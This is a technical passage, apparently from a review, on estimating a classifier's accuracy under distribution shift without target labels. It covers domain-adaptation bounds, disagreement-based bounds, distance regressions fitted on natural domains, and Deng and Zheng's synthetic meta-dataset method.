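The 2006 version used the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which PAD approximates. That divergence compares only regions that a single classifier can mark out, but step 2 concerns the region where two classifiers disagree. For instance, two linear classifiers with parallel boundaries can disagree on just the strip between them, which no single linear classifier can mark out.

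### Distance without damage, and damage without distance

Suppose a network computes two features, one horizontal and one vertical. The negative class has its mean at −2 on the horizontal axis and the positive class at +2. Both classes have mean 0 on the vertical axis and variance 1 in every direction, and they are equally common. The classifier labels an input positive if its horizontal value is above zero, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%.

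The table gives the terms of the bound for three targets, using straight-line classifiers and no sampling error. In the first target, every input moves up by 3, and in the second, every input moves right by 3. Each input keeps its label in both. In the third, the inputs stay where they are and the labels swap. The source error is 2.3% in all three cases.

| Target | FD | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on error | True error |
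|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up by 3 | 9 | 86.6% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| Moved right by 3 | 9 | 43.7% | 30.9% | 76.8% | 42.1% |
| Labels reversed | 0 | 0% | 100% | 102.3% | 97.7% |

Moving the data up doesn't change accuracy, because the classifier ignores the vertical axis. Moving the data right puts the mean of the negative class at +1, so the classifier labels most of that class positive and accuracy falls to about 58%. FD is 9 in both cases, so no regression on FD alone can predict both accuracies.

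PAD does even worse here. With the best straight-line domain classifier, it is 1.73 for the harmless move and only 0.87 for the harmful one. The harmful move puts the negative class close to where the positive class used to be. This overlap makes the two datasets hard to tell apart and also makes the classifier fail.

Reversing the labels gives a distance of zero but an accuracy of 2.3%. Only $\lambda$ reflects the change, because any classifier that is right about an input in one dataset is wrong about it in the other, so its two errors always add up to 100%.

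Harmless shifts with large distances also occur in real data, such as the Caltech photographs. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports them in tabular data too. On four datasets, methods that compare features, including MMD, distinguished shifted batches from unshifted ones with an AUC of at least 0.9, although accuracy had barely fallen.

### From a bound to a prediction

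The bound guarantees a low error when all three terms are small, but the error can also be low when the distance is large. The upward move shows how far below the bound the error can be. The bound has to hold for every straight-line classifier, including those that rely on the vertical axis, so it is no tighter for this one, which does not rely on that axis.

A second difficulty is that nobody can compute $\lambda$ without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that someone with enough labels to estimate it would have little need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible. This is plausible for reviews, because one classifier that recognises words of praise and complaint should work for most products. In 2006 they had acknowledged that one could construct a labelling rule that is simple on the source and completely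 different on the target, but they believed realistic problems are not like this.

PAD can also be too small to give a valid upper bound, which requires a number at least as large as the true divergence. It can fall below the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which is itself only a lower limit on the divergence in the 2010 bound.

Finite samples add a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

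where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For the reviews, $d$ was 1,601 and there were at least 5,000 unlabelled examples of each kind of product. With 5,000 examples, the term is about 9.7, though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left it out and presented their curves as illustrations of the bound's shape, not as estimates of the error.

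The relationship between distance and error did have the shape the theory predicts. Classifiers trained on one kind of product and tested on clothing had higher error when that kind of product was more distant from clothing. The theory therefore makes a correlation between distance and error plausible, but the slope of the line has to be estimated from data.

An earlier experiment shows why the source error cannot be left out either. Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features:

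| Features | PAD | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of them | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Combinations chosen to behave alike in both kinds of text | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the two kinds of text look alike, but they also made nouns and verbs harder to tell apart. A small distance can therefore mean that the features have lost information the task needs.

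### No estimator works for every shift

Better distances cannot solve this problem completely, because the same unlabelled data can be compatible with very different accuracies. Suppose the target lies 3 units to the right because a faulty scanner added 3 to every reading. Each patient's diagnosis is the same as before, and accuracy is 58%, as in the table. Now suppose the scanner works, but the hospital has a new mix of patients whose readings happen to have the same distribution as the shifted ones. If a given reading is as likely to mean disease as it was in the source, the old boundary is still the best one, and accuracy is about 96%. A method that uses only the classifier, the source set and the unlabelled target set must give the same estimate in both cases.

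Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, the data determine the target accuracy only if the source distribution and the target inputs together fix $P_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label for each target input. If two versions of $P_T(y \mid x)$ remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, so no method can work for all shifts. In their example, the same unlabelled data imply one error under covariate shift and another under label shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) had earlier studied, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, what one must assume about the two distributions to learn, rather than evaluate, a classifier for unlabelled target data.

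Every method therefore relies on some assumption, such as covariate shift, under which $P_T(y \mid x) = P_S(y \mid x)$. A distance regression instead assumes that distance and accuracy have the same relation on the target as on the shifts used to fit it.

The two-feature example shows what happens when this is false. Moving the data right by 1, 2 and 3 gives FDs of 1, 4 and 9 and accuracies of 92%, 75% and 58%. A straight line fitted to these points predicts 57% at a distance of 9, which is nearly correct for the rightward move but 41 points too low for the upward move. A line fitted only to upward moves predicts 97.7% at every distance, which is 40 points too high for the rightward move. A line fitted to both kinds of move predicts 77% at a distance of 9, which is about 20 points off for either. Fitting to more varied shifts does not help if the distance does not distinguish harmful shifts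 from harmless ones.

The assumption can also fail for a regression that uses confidence instead of distance. Garg and colleagues found that a regression fitted on DoC did poorly when the target contained new subpopulations, meaning unfamiliar varieties of the source classes.

### A bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), tried to obtain a bound that people could use. The older bound is so loose partly because it covers every classifier in the family, while a hospital cares about only one. They define the disagreement discrepancy between the classifier $h$ and any other classifier $h'$ as

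$$\Delta(h,h') = P_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - P_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)].$$

If $h'$ were the true labelling rule $y^*$, disagreement with it would be error, so $\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$ exactly. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a linear classifier that agrees with $h$ on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. They then assume that the truth is no worse than the critic, that is, $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

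$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples. With 1,000 examples of each and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root adds 10.7 points.

The critic can use either the features or the logits, which are the class scores the network computes from the features. In the two-feature example, the logits depend only on the horizontal axis. Moving the data up leaves them unchanged, so no critic that uses the logits can produce a discrepancy, and the bound is 2.3% before the sampling term. A critic that also uses the vertical axis raises the bound to roughly 36%, still far below the older bound of 93.5%. When the data moves to the right, the worst critic labels every input negative. It disagrees with the classifier on 92.1% of target inputs and 50% of source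 inputs, so the bound is 2.3 + 42.1 = 44.4%, against a true error of 42.1%. When the labels are reversed, the bound is again 2.3%, but the true error is 97.7%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method, DIS², on 11 collections of images with natural and synthetic shifts. They compared it with AC, DoC and average thresholded confidence (ATC), which predicts accuracy as the share of target examples whose confidence is above a learned threshold. The table gives the MAE and the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted.

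| Method | Error no higher than predicted | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.0% | 10.9 |
| DoC | 16.7% | 10.6 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.7 |
| DIS², features | 100% | 28.1 |
| DIS², logits | 98.9% | 14.9 |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 |

An estimator that overestimated and underestimated accuracy equally often would score 50% in the middle column. The confidence methods therefore overestimated accuracy in most cases, and they did so by more as the true accuracy fell. DIS² with logits rarely overestimated it, but its average error was more than twice that of ATC. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid installing a bad classifier might accept the larger error.

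The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, for which the logit version was valid in only 75% of cases. This is because a critic with a large discrepancy also works as a domain classifier, by assigning to the target every input on which it disagrees with $h$. Its accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$, so a discrepancy of 0.6 would let it identify the domain of 80% of inputs. Training that prevents the domains from being told apart keeps the discrepancy small whether or not the classifier is right, and should make PAD misleadingly small for the same reason.

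*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Where the source and target overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with $h$ on similar inputs, so it disagrees more than necessary. Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and use it to give less weight to target examples that look like source examples. This made the bounds tighter while keeping them reliable. They also derive a general version for labelling rules that differ between source and target, but it contains $\lambda$ again, which they set to zero in practice.

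Disagreement can also serve as an alarm instead of a bound. Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrain the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on labelled source examples. If the model can do both with unusual ease, the shift in that batch is probably harmful. In their tests, the signal tracked the damage a shift caused more closely than the size of the shift. But their proof covers only very large shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

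### New populations and faulty data

Information from outside the dataset can sometimes show why the inputs have changed when the inputs alone cannot. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a program that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Suppose recorded listening falls. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their risk of cancelling has not changed.

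Two common estimators each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled past customers who resemble the current ones, which assumes that a given record still implies the same risk. Optimal transport matches current records to past ones with the least total movement, as in the Wasserstein distance, and carries over the labels, which assumes that outcomes stayed the same as the records moved. In the two-feature example, with enough data, importance weighting would predict 96% for the rightward move and optimal transport 58%, whatever caused the move.

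Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the average error in predicting F1. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that were real with the share of real cancellations that the program found.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
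| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, an estimator did worse than simply predicting no change. When both causes were present, neither estimator beat that baseline.

Their solution uses the logs of the software that prepares the data, which can show, for example, whether a match failed or how old a record is. They reproduce the identified faults in labelled past data, reweight those data to match the current population using only the unaffected features, and measure the classifier's performance on the result. Across twelve datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in predicted accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change.

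The same tests can show which faults are worth repairing. In one simulated week, the program failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing this would have improved its predictions very little. But the method depends on knowing the faults, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had identified all of them. It can also miss population changes that the unaffected features do not reflect. In another week, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall.

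## How well does distance work when labelled natural domains are available for fitting?

A distance regression can succeed only if the shifts it is fitted on resemble the target shift. Natural shifts are the most likely to, but fitting on them requires several labelled datasets for the same task. Language processing has long had such data, because researchers have labelled news, emails, reviews and other kinds of text in the same way. They usually call each kind a domain.

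The first attempts predate modern neural networks. *Automatic Prediction of Parser Accuracy* (Ravi, Knight and Soricut, 2008) predicted the accuracy on new text of a parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences. Kashyap and colleagues describe the measure in that paper as based on cross-entropy, which is high when a model of one text predicts the words of another badly. *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation* (Van Asch and Daelemans, 2010) compared word distributions and found a linear relation between their similarity and the accuracy of part-of-speech taggers. Elsahar and Gallé point out that many of these early measures relied on hand-crafted features and shallow models, so they tested the idea on neural networks.

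### One line per classifier

The first task was to classify reviews as positive (four or five stars) or negative (one to three). The 23 domains were 21 categories of Amazon products, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews, each with 10,000 training reviews and 1,000 test reviews. Training a classifier on each domain and testing it on each of the others gives 23 × 22 = 506 source-target pairs. The second task, tagging words with their parts of speech, used eight kinds of English text, which gives 56 pairs.

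For each pair, Elsahar and Gallé set the target aside, fitted the usual straight line to other domains, and compared the predicted drop with the real one. They fitted a separate line for each source classifier because the relation between distance and drop varied by source.

Besides PAD, PAD* and DoC, the paper tested a calibrated version of DoC and reverse classification accuracy (RCA). Calibration divides the network's class scores by a constant chosen to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy on labelled source data. RCA trains a second classifier on the target data, using the first classifier's predictions as labels. If the second classifier does much worse than the first on source data, the shift is probably large. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

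| Measure | Sentiment, MAE | Sentiment, largest error | Tagging, MAE | Tagging, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| RCA | 2.88 | 7.17 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| DoC | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| DoC, calibrated | 2.67 | 8.13 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| All measures together | 2.22 | 5.02 | 1.03 | 1.78 |

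On sentiment, every measure easily beat the baseline, and PAD* cut the baseline's error by more than half. On tagging, PAD* only tied with plain DoC, and both improved on the baseline by less than 0.2 points. RCA, calibrated DoC and PAD did worse than the baseline, although Elsahar and Gallé write that all the measures improved on it. The drops in tagging accuracy varied little, which left little for a distance to explain. With only eight domains, each line was also fitted to a handful of points, and a badly estimated slope can easily give worse predictions than no slope at all. Elsahar and Gallé suggest that combining all the measures did not help because there were so few points.

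Some of the remaining error on sentiment comes from the limited size of the test sets. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 random reviews will be off by about 0.9 points on average. Even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would therefore appear to miss by almost a point on average.

The sentiment experiment was also favourable to distance. In 420 of the 506 pairs, both source and target were Amazon categories, and so were most of the domains available for fitting. Elsahar and Gallé added Yelp and IMDB because they worried that reviews from a single website would be too alike, but two domains out of 23 can't change the average much.

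### How many labelled domains are enough?

Elsahar and Gallé repeated the experiment with fewer fitting domains, drawing five random selections of each size. The error fell as the number of domains rose, and they judged it acceptable with three or more. They didn't define "acceptable", and one unusual domain can greatly change a straight line fitted to only three points.

At 1,000 test reviews per domain, three domains require 3,000 labels in addition to those for the source. Someone without labelled domains would do better to label part of the target. For a classifier with 85% accuracy, 200 random target reviews give an estimate that is off by about 2 points on average, which is similar to the error of PAD*. The regression is worthwhile mainly when the labelled domains already exist, or when new targets arrive so often that labelling even 200 examples from each is too much work. The regression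 line must be refitted for each new classifier, but the same labels can be reused if the task is the same.

### Differences that are irrelevant to the task

PAD's success on sentiment depends on the data. The table compares the MAEs above with those from the domain-tag experiment, in which each review carried a meaningless tag identifying its dataset.

| Measure | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
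| Mean drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 4.35 |
| RCA | 2.88 | 3.63 |
| DoC | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| DoC, calibrated | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.60 |
| All measures together | 2.22 | 3.02 |

The two domain-classifier distances went from best to worst, while both versions of DoC hardly changed. DoC depends on the classifier's confidence that a review is positive or negative, which the tag barely affects. PAD tied with the baseline because it was at its maximum for every pair.

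The damage to PAD* was mostly confined to shallow task classifiers, whose features still reveal the tag. This may be because the tag is the same on every training review, so it doesn't help the classifier predict labels, but little in training pushes the classifier to remove it. Traces of the tag then fade only as successive layers recombine the features. The choice of task classifier therefore affects the distance as well as the accuracy, and a search for the most accurate classifier may well select a shallow one.

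A user can detect this failure without labels by checking whether PAD or PAD* is close to its maximum for every domain. If it is, DoC is the safer choice.

### Which distance works best?

Kashyap and colleagues computed correlations between 12 distances and the drop in performance across 130 source-target pairs. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to tag parts of speech, recognise names and classify sentiment. The table gives some of the results. CORAL compares the covariances of the features, and the cosine distance depends on the angle between feature vectors.

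| Measure | Tagging | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| JS divergence (word frequencies) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence (word frequencies) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Kashyap and colleagues recommend PAD as a reliable indicator and the JS divergence as a strong baseline that takes little compute, and they advise against the cosine distance despite its popularity. A "reliable" indicator can still be inaccurate, since a correlation of 0.54 means that a straight line accounts for only 29% of the variance in the drops, and a correlation of 0.43 for only 18%.

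Simple word counts did best on sentiment, with correlations above 0.7, but the evidence is weak because the task had only five domains and so 20 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.40 to 0.88 for the Rényi divergence and from 0.13 to 0.79 for PAD. Word frequencies also gave good results on tagging, where earlier work had traced many errors to words missing from the training data. They did well there because they measure the change in vocabulary that causes those errors.

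These correlations look weak compared with the results of Elsahar and Gallé, who found that PAD halved the baseline's error on sentiment. One possible reason is that they fitted a separate line for each source classifier. A single correlation over all pairs mixes classifiers with different slopes, and can be low even if distance predicts the drop well for each classifier.

Another possible reason is that a dataset may not be a single domain. Kashyap and colleagues tested this with silhouette scores, which measure whether examples lie closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one. A score near 1 indicates well-separated datasets, a score near 0 indicates overlap, and a negative score means that most examples would fit better in another dataset. Nearly all the scores were slightly negative, between −0.28 and 0. The clearest exception was sentiment measured with the JS divergence,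 at 0.02, and sentiment also had the highest correlations. Three tasks are too few to establish a link between separation and correlation, but the scores suggest that labels such as "weblogs" and "emails" are a poor way to divide text. Kashyap and colleagues recommend grouping texts by their features instead. They also warn that when datasets overlap, other differences, such as class frequencies, may cause the drop in performance.

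The space in which one measures a distance can matter more than the formula. In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) divided a simulated university campus into 20 areas, trained networks on the radio signals in each area and tested them in the others. One task was to choose the best of 32 antenna beams for each user. The distance between the mean signals of two areas correlated at only 0.06 with the performance drop on this task. The correlation rose to 0.79 when the researchers measured the distance after applying UMAP, which reduces each data point to a few numbers (here two) while keeping similar points close together.

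Their other task was to compress the description of a radio channel. On the raw signals, PAD had the highest correlation with the drop in performance, 0.64. After UMAP, the distance between means had a correlation of 0.86. However, performance on this task doesn't need predicting, because anyone can measure the error without labels by compressing and reconstructing the target data.

Morais and colleagues also report correlations near zero for MMD on both tasks, but these are hard to believe. Their linear MMD is the squared distance between the means. After UMAP, it had a correlation of 0.04 on the compression task, compared with 0.86 for the unsquared distance. Squaring is very unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the MMD results probably reflect some detail of the computation.

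The other correlations may also be somewhat optimistic because, according to the paper's formula, they include each area paired with itself, where the drop is zero and the distance is usually small. All 20 areas belong to one campus. Morais and colleagues computed the UMAP coordinates for all the areas together, so adding an area would require recomputing them. They did not fit a regression, so the size of its prediction errors is unknown.

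### When domains are almost equally difficult

Sometimes ranking the domains by accuracy matters more than predicting the exact accuracies. For example, a company that filters offensive messages may want to know in which cities its filter will work worst. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with tweets from 15 American cities and reviews of 15 kinds of Amazon product.

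They trained a classifier on one domain, had a second model predict which of its answers were wrong, and estimated accuracy as the share of answers the second model did not flag. This method is not a distance regression, and it needs labels from only one domain. Despite its name, their "semantic drift" baseline does not measure the distance between source and target data, because it compares the wording of the predicted label with that of the possible labels.

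With the best error predictor, the average Spearman correlation between the estimated and true order was 0.64 for the cities but only 0.39 for the products. Several predictors that did well on the cities had correlations near zero on the products. Gemma-3-12B, the best on the cities, fell to −0.02.

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of the true accuracies. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across products. To test this, they created artificial predictions with larger gaps between domains, and the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. It rose most reliably when they put the extra errors on examples that the second model had already flagged. That part of the test is partly circular, because it makes the second model's predictions correct by design.

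The same limit applies to distance regressions. If the accuracies of several domains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, predicting the mean for every domain gives an average error of 1.2 points. A regression with an average error of 2.15 points, as PAD* had on sentiment, would do worse than predicting the mean and would often put the domains in the wrong order. Small test sets also make the order harder to predict. Each city had roughly 930 tweets, so its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone, and even a perfect method could not reproduce the measured order exactly.

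It is therefore worth checking how much accuracy varies across the labelled domains before using any of these methods. If it hardly varies, their mean accuracy is probably the best available prediction for a similar new domain.

### Adding other information to the regression

A regression can use other predictors as well as distance. In *DA-Pred*, Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) predicted how the quality of a language model's summaries changes between domains. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 14 collections of documents, including medical articles, patents, court cases, news and conversations. They measured quality with a score that combined overlap with human summaries, factual accuracy and another language model's ratings.

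The regression used the similarity between the two collections (such as their shared vocabulary), properties of the target text (such as the complexity of its sentences), and the quality scores on the source. On 392 examples, ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) achieved an R² of 0.92, accounting for 92% of the variance in the outcome. The average error was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. With only word-based measures, R² was 0.41.

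This high figure is weak evidence of how well distance works. When Afzal and colleagues automatically selected the most informative inputs, the eight chosen most often were all quality scores on the source. These scores have a built-in advantage because the outcome is the difference between the source score and the target score. If the two scores varied independently and by the same amount, the source score alone would account for half the variance in the difference.

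The test may also have been too easy. Afzal and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, on source-target pairs drawn from the same 14 collections. Unless they kept all the pairs with a given target together, most targets in the test pairs also appeared in the fitting data, paired with other sources. The regression could then have predicted the score on patents, for instance, from how well the model summarised patents in the fitting pairs.

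A trial on four new collections is closer to real use. The predicted changes were within 0.08 of the average changes judged by people, including one very large drop on medical research articles (0.86 predicted, 0.90 judged). This is encouraging, but the trial covered only 25 summaries, and the correlation between the judges' scores was just 0.4.

### Different tasks and fine-tuning

Distance can be misleading when the target domains differ in difficulty as well as in appearance. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DAUPNet*, trained a network on everyday photographs to outline objects, then gave it one labelled example from each new domain. Chest X-rays were the farthest of the four domains from the photographs, with an MMD of 0.49, yet the network scored highest on them, at 91.5 out of 100. It scored lowest on aerial images, at 46.7, although they were closer, with an MMD of 0.38. Yuan and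 colleagues note that the structures in chest X-rays are relatively stable, whereas the aerial images contain long, thin roads against complex backgrounds. The distance was computed from whole images and does not reflect how hard the objects are to outline.

Fine-tuning also changes which accuracy needs to be predicted. A hospital that installs a classifier unchanged wants to know its accuracy on new scans. If the hospital can label some of its scans and fine-tunes the classifier on them, it wants to know the accuracy afterwards. A large distance may mean low accuracy for the unchanged classifier but not for the fine-tuned one, since training on the new labels can recover much of the lost accuracy.

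Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, examined accuracy after fine-tuning in more than 42,000 experiments on images. They trained networks on four source datasets and fine-tuned them on 12 targets, which ranged from photographs of pets to medical images. They compared 23 predictors, including FD and MMD with a cubic kernel, and distinguished between two outcomes. One was the final accuracy, $a_{\text{pre}}$. The other was the relative gain over a network that started from random weights and reached accuracy $a_{\text{rand}}$:

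$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{a_{\text{pre}} - a_{\text{rand}}}{a_{\text{pre}}}.$$

If a pretrained network reaches 90% accuracy and one trained from scratch reaches 60%, the relative gain is 0.33. If the network trained from scratch reaches 88% instead, the gain falls to 0.02, although the pretrained network's accuracy is the same.

When both the images and the classes changed, more distant targets tended to have higher final accuracy. Sorkhei and colleagues suggest that this is because the distances don't account for the difficulty of the task. Accuracy can be higher on a distant dataset with five easy classes than on a nearby one with hundreds of similar classes. The same distances were mostly good predictors of the relative gain, which was larger for targets closer to the source.

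In another experiment, Sorkhei and colleagues kept the same 345 classes and changed only the style of the images. The distances then predicted final accuracy better, and they predicted the relative gain better than the existing predictors designed for fine-tuning did. This supports the view that distance is informative mainly when the task stays the same, as it did in the sentiment and tagging experiments.

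The most consistent predictor was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour test on the target dataset. The test classifies each labelled target image by the labels of the 200 others most similar to it in the pretrained network's features. It requires target labels, but anyone planning to fine-tune a classifier must collect those anyway.

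## How does a regressor trained on synthetic datasets predict accuracy?

Elsahar and Gallé could fit their lines to about twenty kinds of review because customers had already labelled the reviews with stars. Images rarely come with such labels. A regression needs many labelled datasets that contain the same classes as the source set but differ from it in some other way. Deng and Zheng found only a few and used five, two of digits and three of photographs. They kept all five for testing and generated the fitting data with a program.

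### Building the meta-dataset

The program starts from a seed set, which consists of labelled images from the source distribution that the classifier did not see in training. (Accuracy on training images would be too high.) For digits, the source set was the training part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the seed set was its test part. For photographs, Deng and Zheng used the training and validation parts of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined each object. They made each sample set in four steps:

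1. Pick a random COCO photograph, cut random patches from it and put them behind the digits or objects in the seed set, in place of the original backgrounds.
2. Choose three of six alterations at random and apply them with random strengths. The six are automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation (moving the image up, down or sideways).
3. Run the classifier on the altered images and record its accuracy, using the original labels.
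4. Compute the mean and covariance of the classifier's features, and their FD from the training set.

Deng and Zheng made 3,000 sample sets of digits, using 2,000 to fit the regressor and 1,000 to validate it. They also made 1,600 sample sets of photographs, with 1,000 for fitting and 600 for validation. The digit sets reused the labels of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which gave about 30 million labelled digits.

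The sample sets are less varied than their number suggests. There are only 20 ways to choose three alterations from six, so many sample sets differ only in their backgrounds and in the strength of the alterations. They also all show the same objects, so none contains a new style of handwriting or an unfamiliar breed of dog. Because the class proportions are the same in every sample set, a regressor fitted on them cannot learn how a change in class frequencies affects accuracy.

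Replacing backgrounds also requires knowing which pixels belong to the object. They are easy to identify in MNIST, whose images are black and white, and COCO supplies object outlines. A chest X-ray has no comparable background, so a hospital would need other alterations, such as changes in contrast or added noise.

Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the alterations can approximate real variation. When the alterations cannot, for instance because the target contains entirely different classes, the regressor still gives an estimate, with no indication that it is wrong.

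### A line and a network

The simpler of the two regressors predicts accuracy as a linear function of FD, $\hat a = w_0 + w_1\,\mathrm{FD}$. Across the sample sets, FD and accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 for both digits and photographs, so a linear fit seemed reasonable.

The other regressor is a small neural network that receives FD, the mean feature vector $\mu$ and a compressed version of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The full matrix is too large to use as an input, so the network learns one weight $c_j$ for each column and replaces each row with its weighted sum:

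$$\sigma_i = \sum_j c_j\,\Sigma_{ij}.$$

This sum equals the covariance between feature $i$ and a single weighted combination of all the features. With $m$ features, the network therefore has $1 + 2m$ inputs. The photograph classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, which gives 4,097 inputs.

The mean adds the direction in which the features moved. In the two-feature example, the harmless upward move and the harmful rightward move have the same FD, but the mean is (0, 3) after the upward move and (3, 0) after the rightward one. A regressor that receives the mean can therefore predict different accuracies for the two targets, but it can learn to do so only if the fitting shifts include both kinds of move.

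### Results on five real datasets

The table compares both regressors with a method that needs no fitting, which predicts that accuracy equals the share of images for which the classifier's highest probability exceeds 0.7. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and USPS contains handwritten digits from American mail. Values are percentages, except the RMSEs, which are in percentage points.

| Test set | True accuracy | Line on FD | Network | Threshold of 0.7 |
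|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| PASCAL | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| **RMSE, digits** | | 9.87 | 1.46 | 18.11 |
| **RMSE, photographs** | | 8.62 | 3.04 | 1.49 |

The network had a much lower RMSE than linear regression on both tasks. The threshold method was best on photographs but failed on digits. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased its RMSE on photographs from 1.49 to 6.96, and nobody can know which threshold is right without target labels.

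The line's largest error on photographs was for Caltech, where it predicted an accuracy almost 14 points too low. Caltech images show one prominent object on a simple background, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the crowded scenes in COCO. Their FD is therefore large, so the line predicts a low accuracy. It ranked the three photograph collections in the reverse of their true order, with Caltech last.

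The network's prediction for Caltech was only 4 points too low. Deng and Zheng suggest that some sample sets may also have had simple backgrounds and high accuracy, so the network could learn from them to discount a large FD. A patch of clear sky would be one such background.

Five test sets are very few, and the low RMSE on digits comes from just two predictions, which missed by 2.06 and 0.03 points. The evidence on photographs is even weaker, because the three true accuracies are so similar that always predicting their mean of 89.5% would give an RMSE of 3.00, slightly better than the network's 3.04. Nobody would know this mean in advance, but the network's predictions did not account for the differences in accuracy between the three collections. The classifier also had some prior exposure to ImageNet, because Deng and Zheng started from a network pretrained on it.

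They also tested both methods on altered versions of the three photograph collections, using changes that the meta-dataset did not include, such as cutting out parts of the image or slanting it. This gave nine test sets, including the originals. The network had a lower error than the line on all nine, while the line did reasonably well on six and failed on the three versions of Caltech. But the nine sets come from only three natural collections.

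### How much data the regressors need

The line worked well with as few as 50 sample sets because it has only two parameters. The network needed far more sets, because a network with thousands of inputs can easily fit accidental patterns when it is trained on few examples. It also needed more images in each set, probably because small sets give noisy estimates of the mean and covariance.

A single slope cannot fit both distant images that are hard to classify and distant images that are easy, so more data would not have corrected the line's prediction for Caltech. Later work therefore focused on giving the regressor a better description of the dataset.

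### Histograms, clusters and extreme examples

The mean and covariance miss many differences between datasets. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, replaced them with three kinds of information:

- **Histograms.** A histogram of each feature records the shape of its distribution, but not how features vary together.
- **Cluster centres.** An algorithm divides the feature cloud into as many clusters as there are classes and records the centre of each.
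- **Extreme examples.** The program picks a random image, then repeatedly adds the image whose features are farthest from those already chosen. This traces the edges of the cloud.

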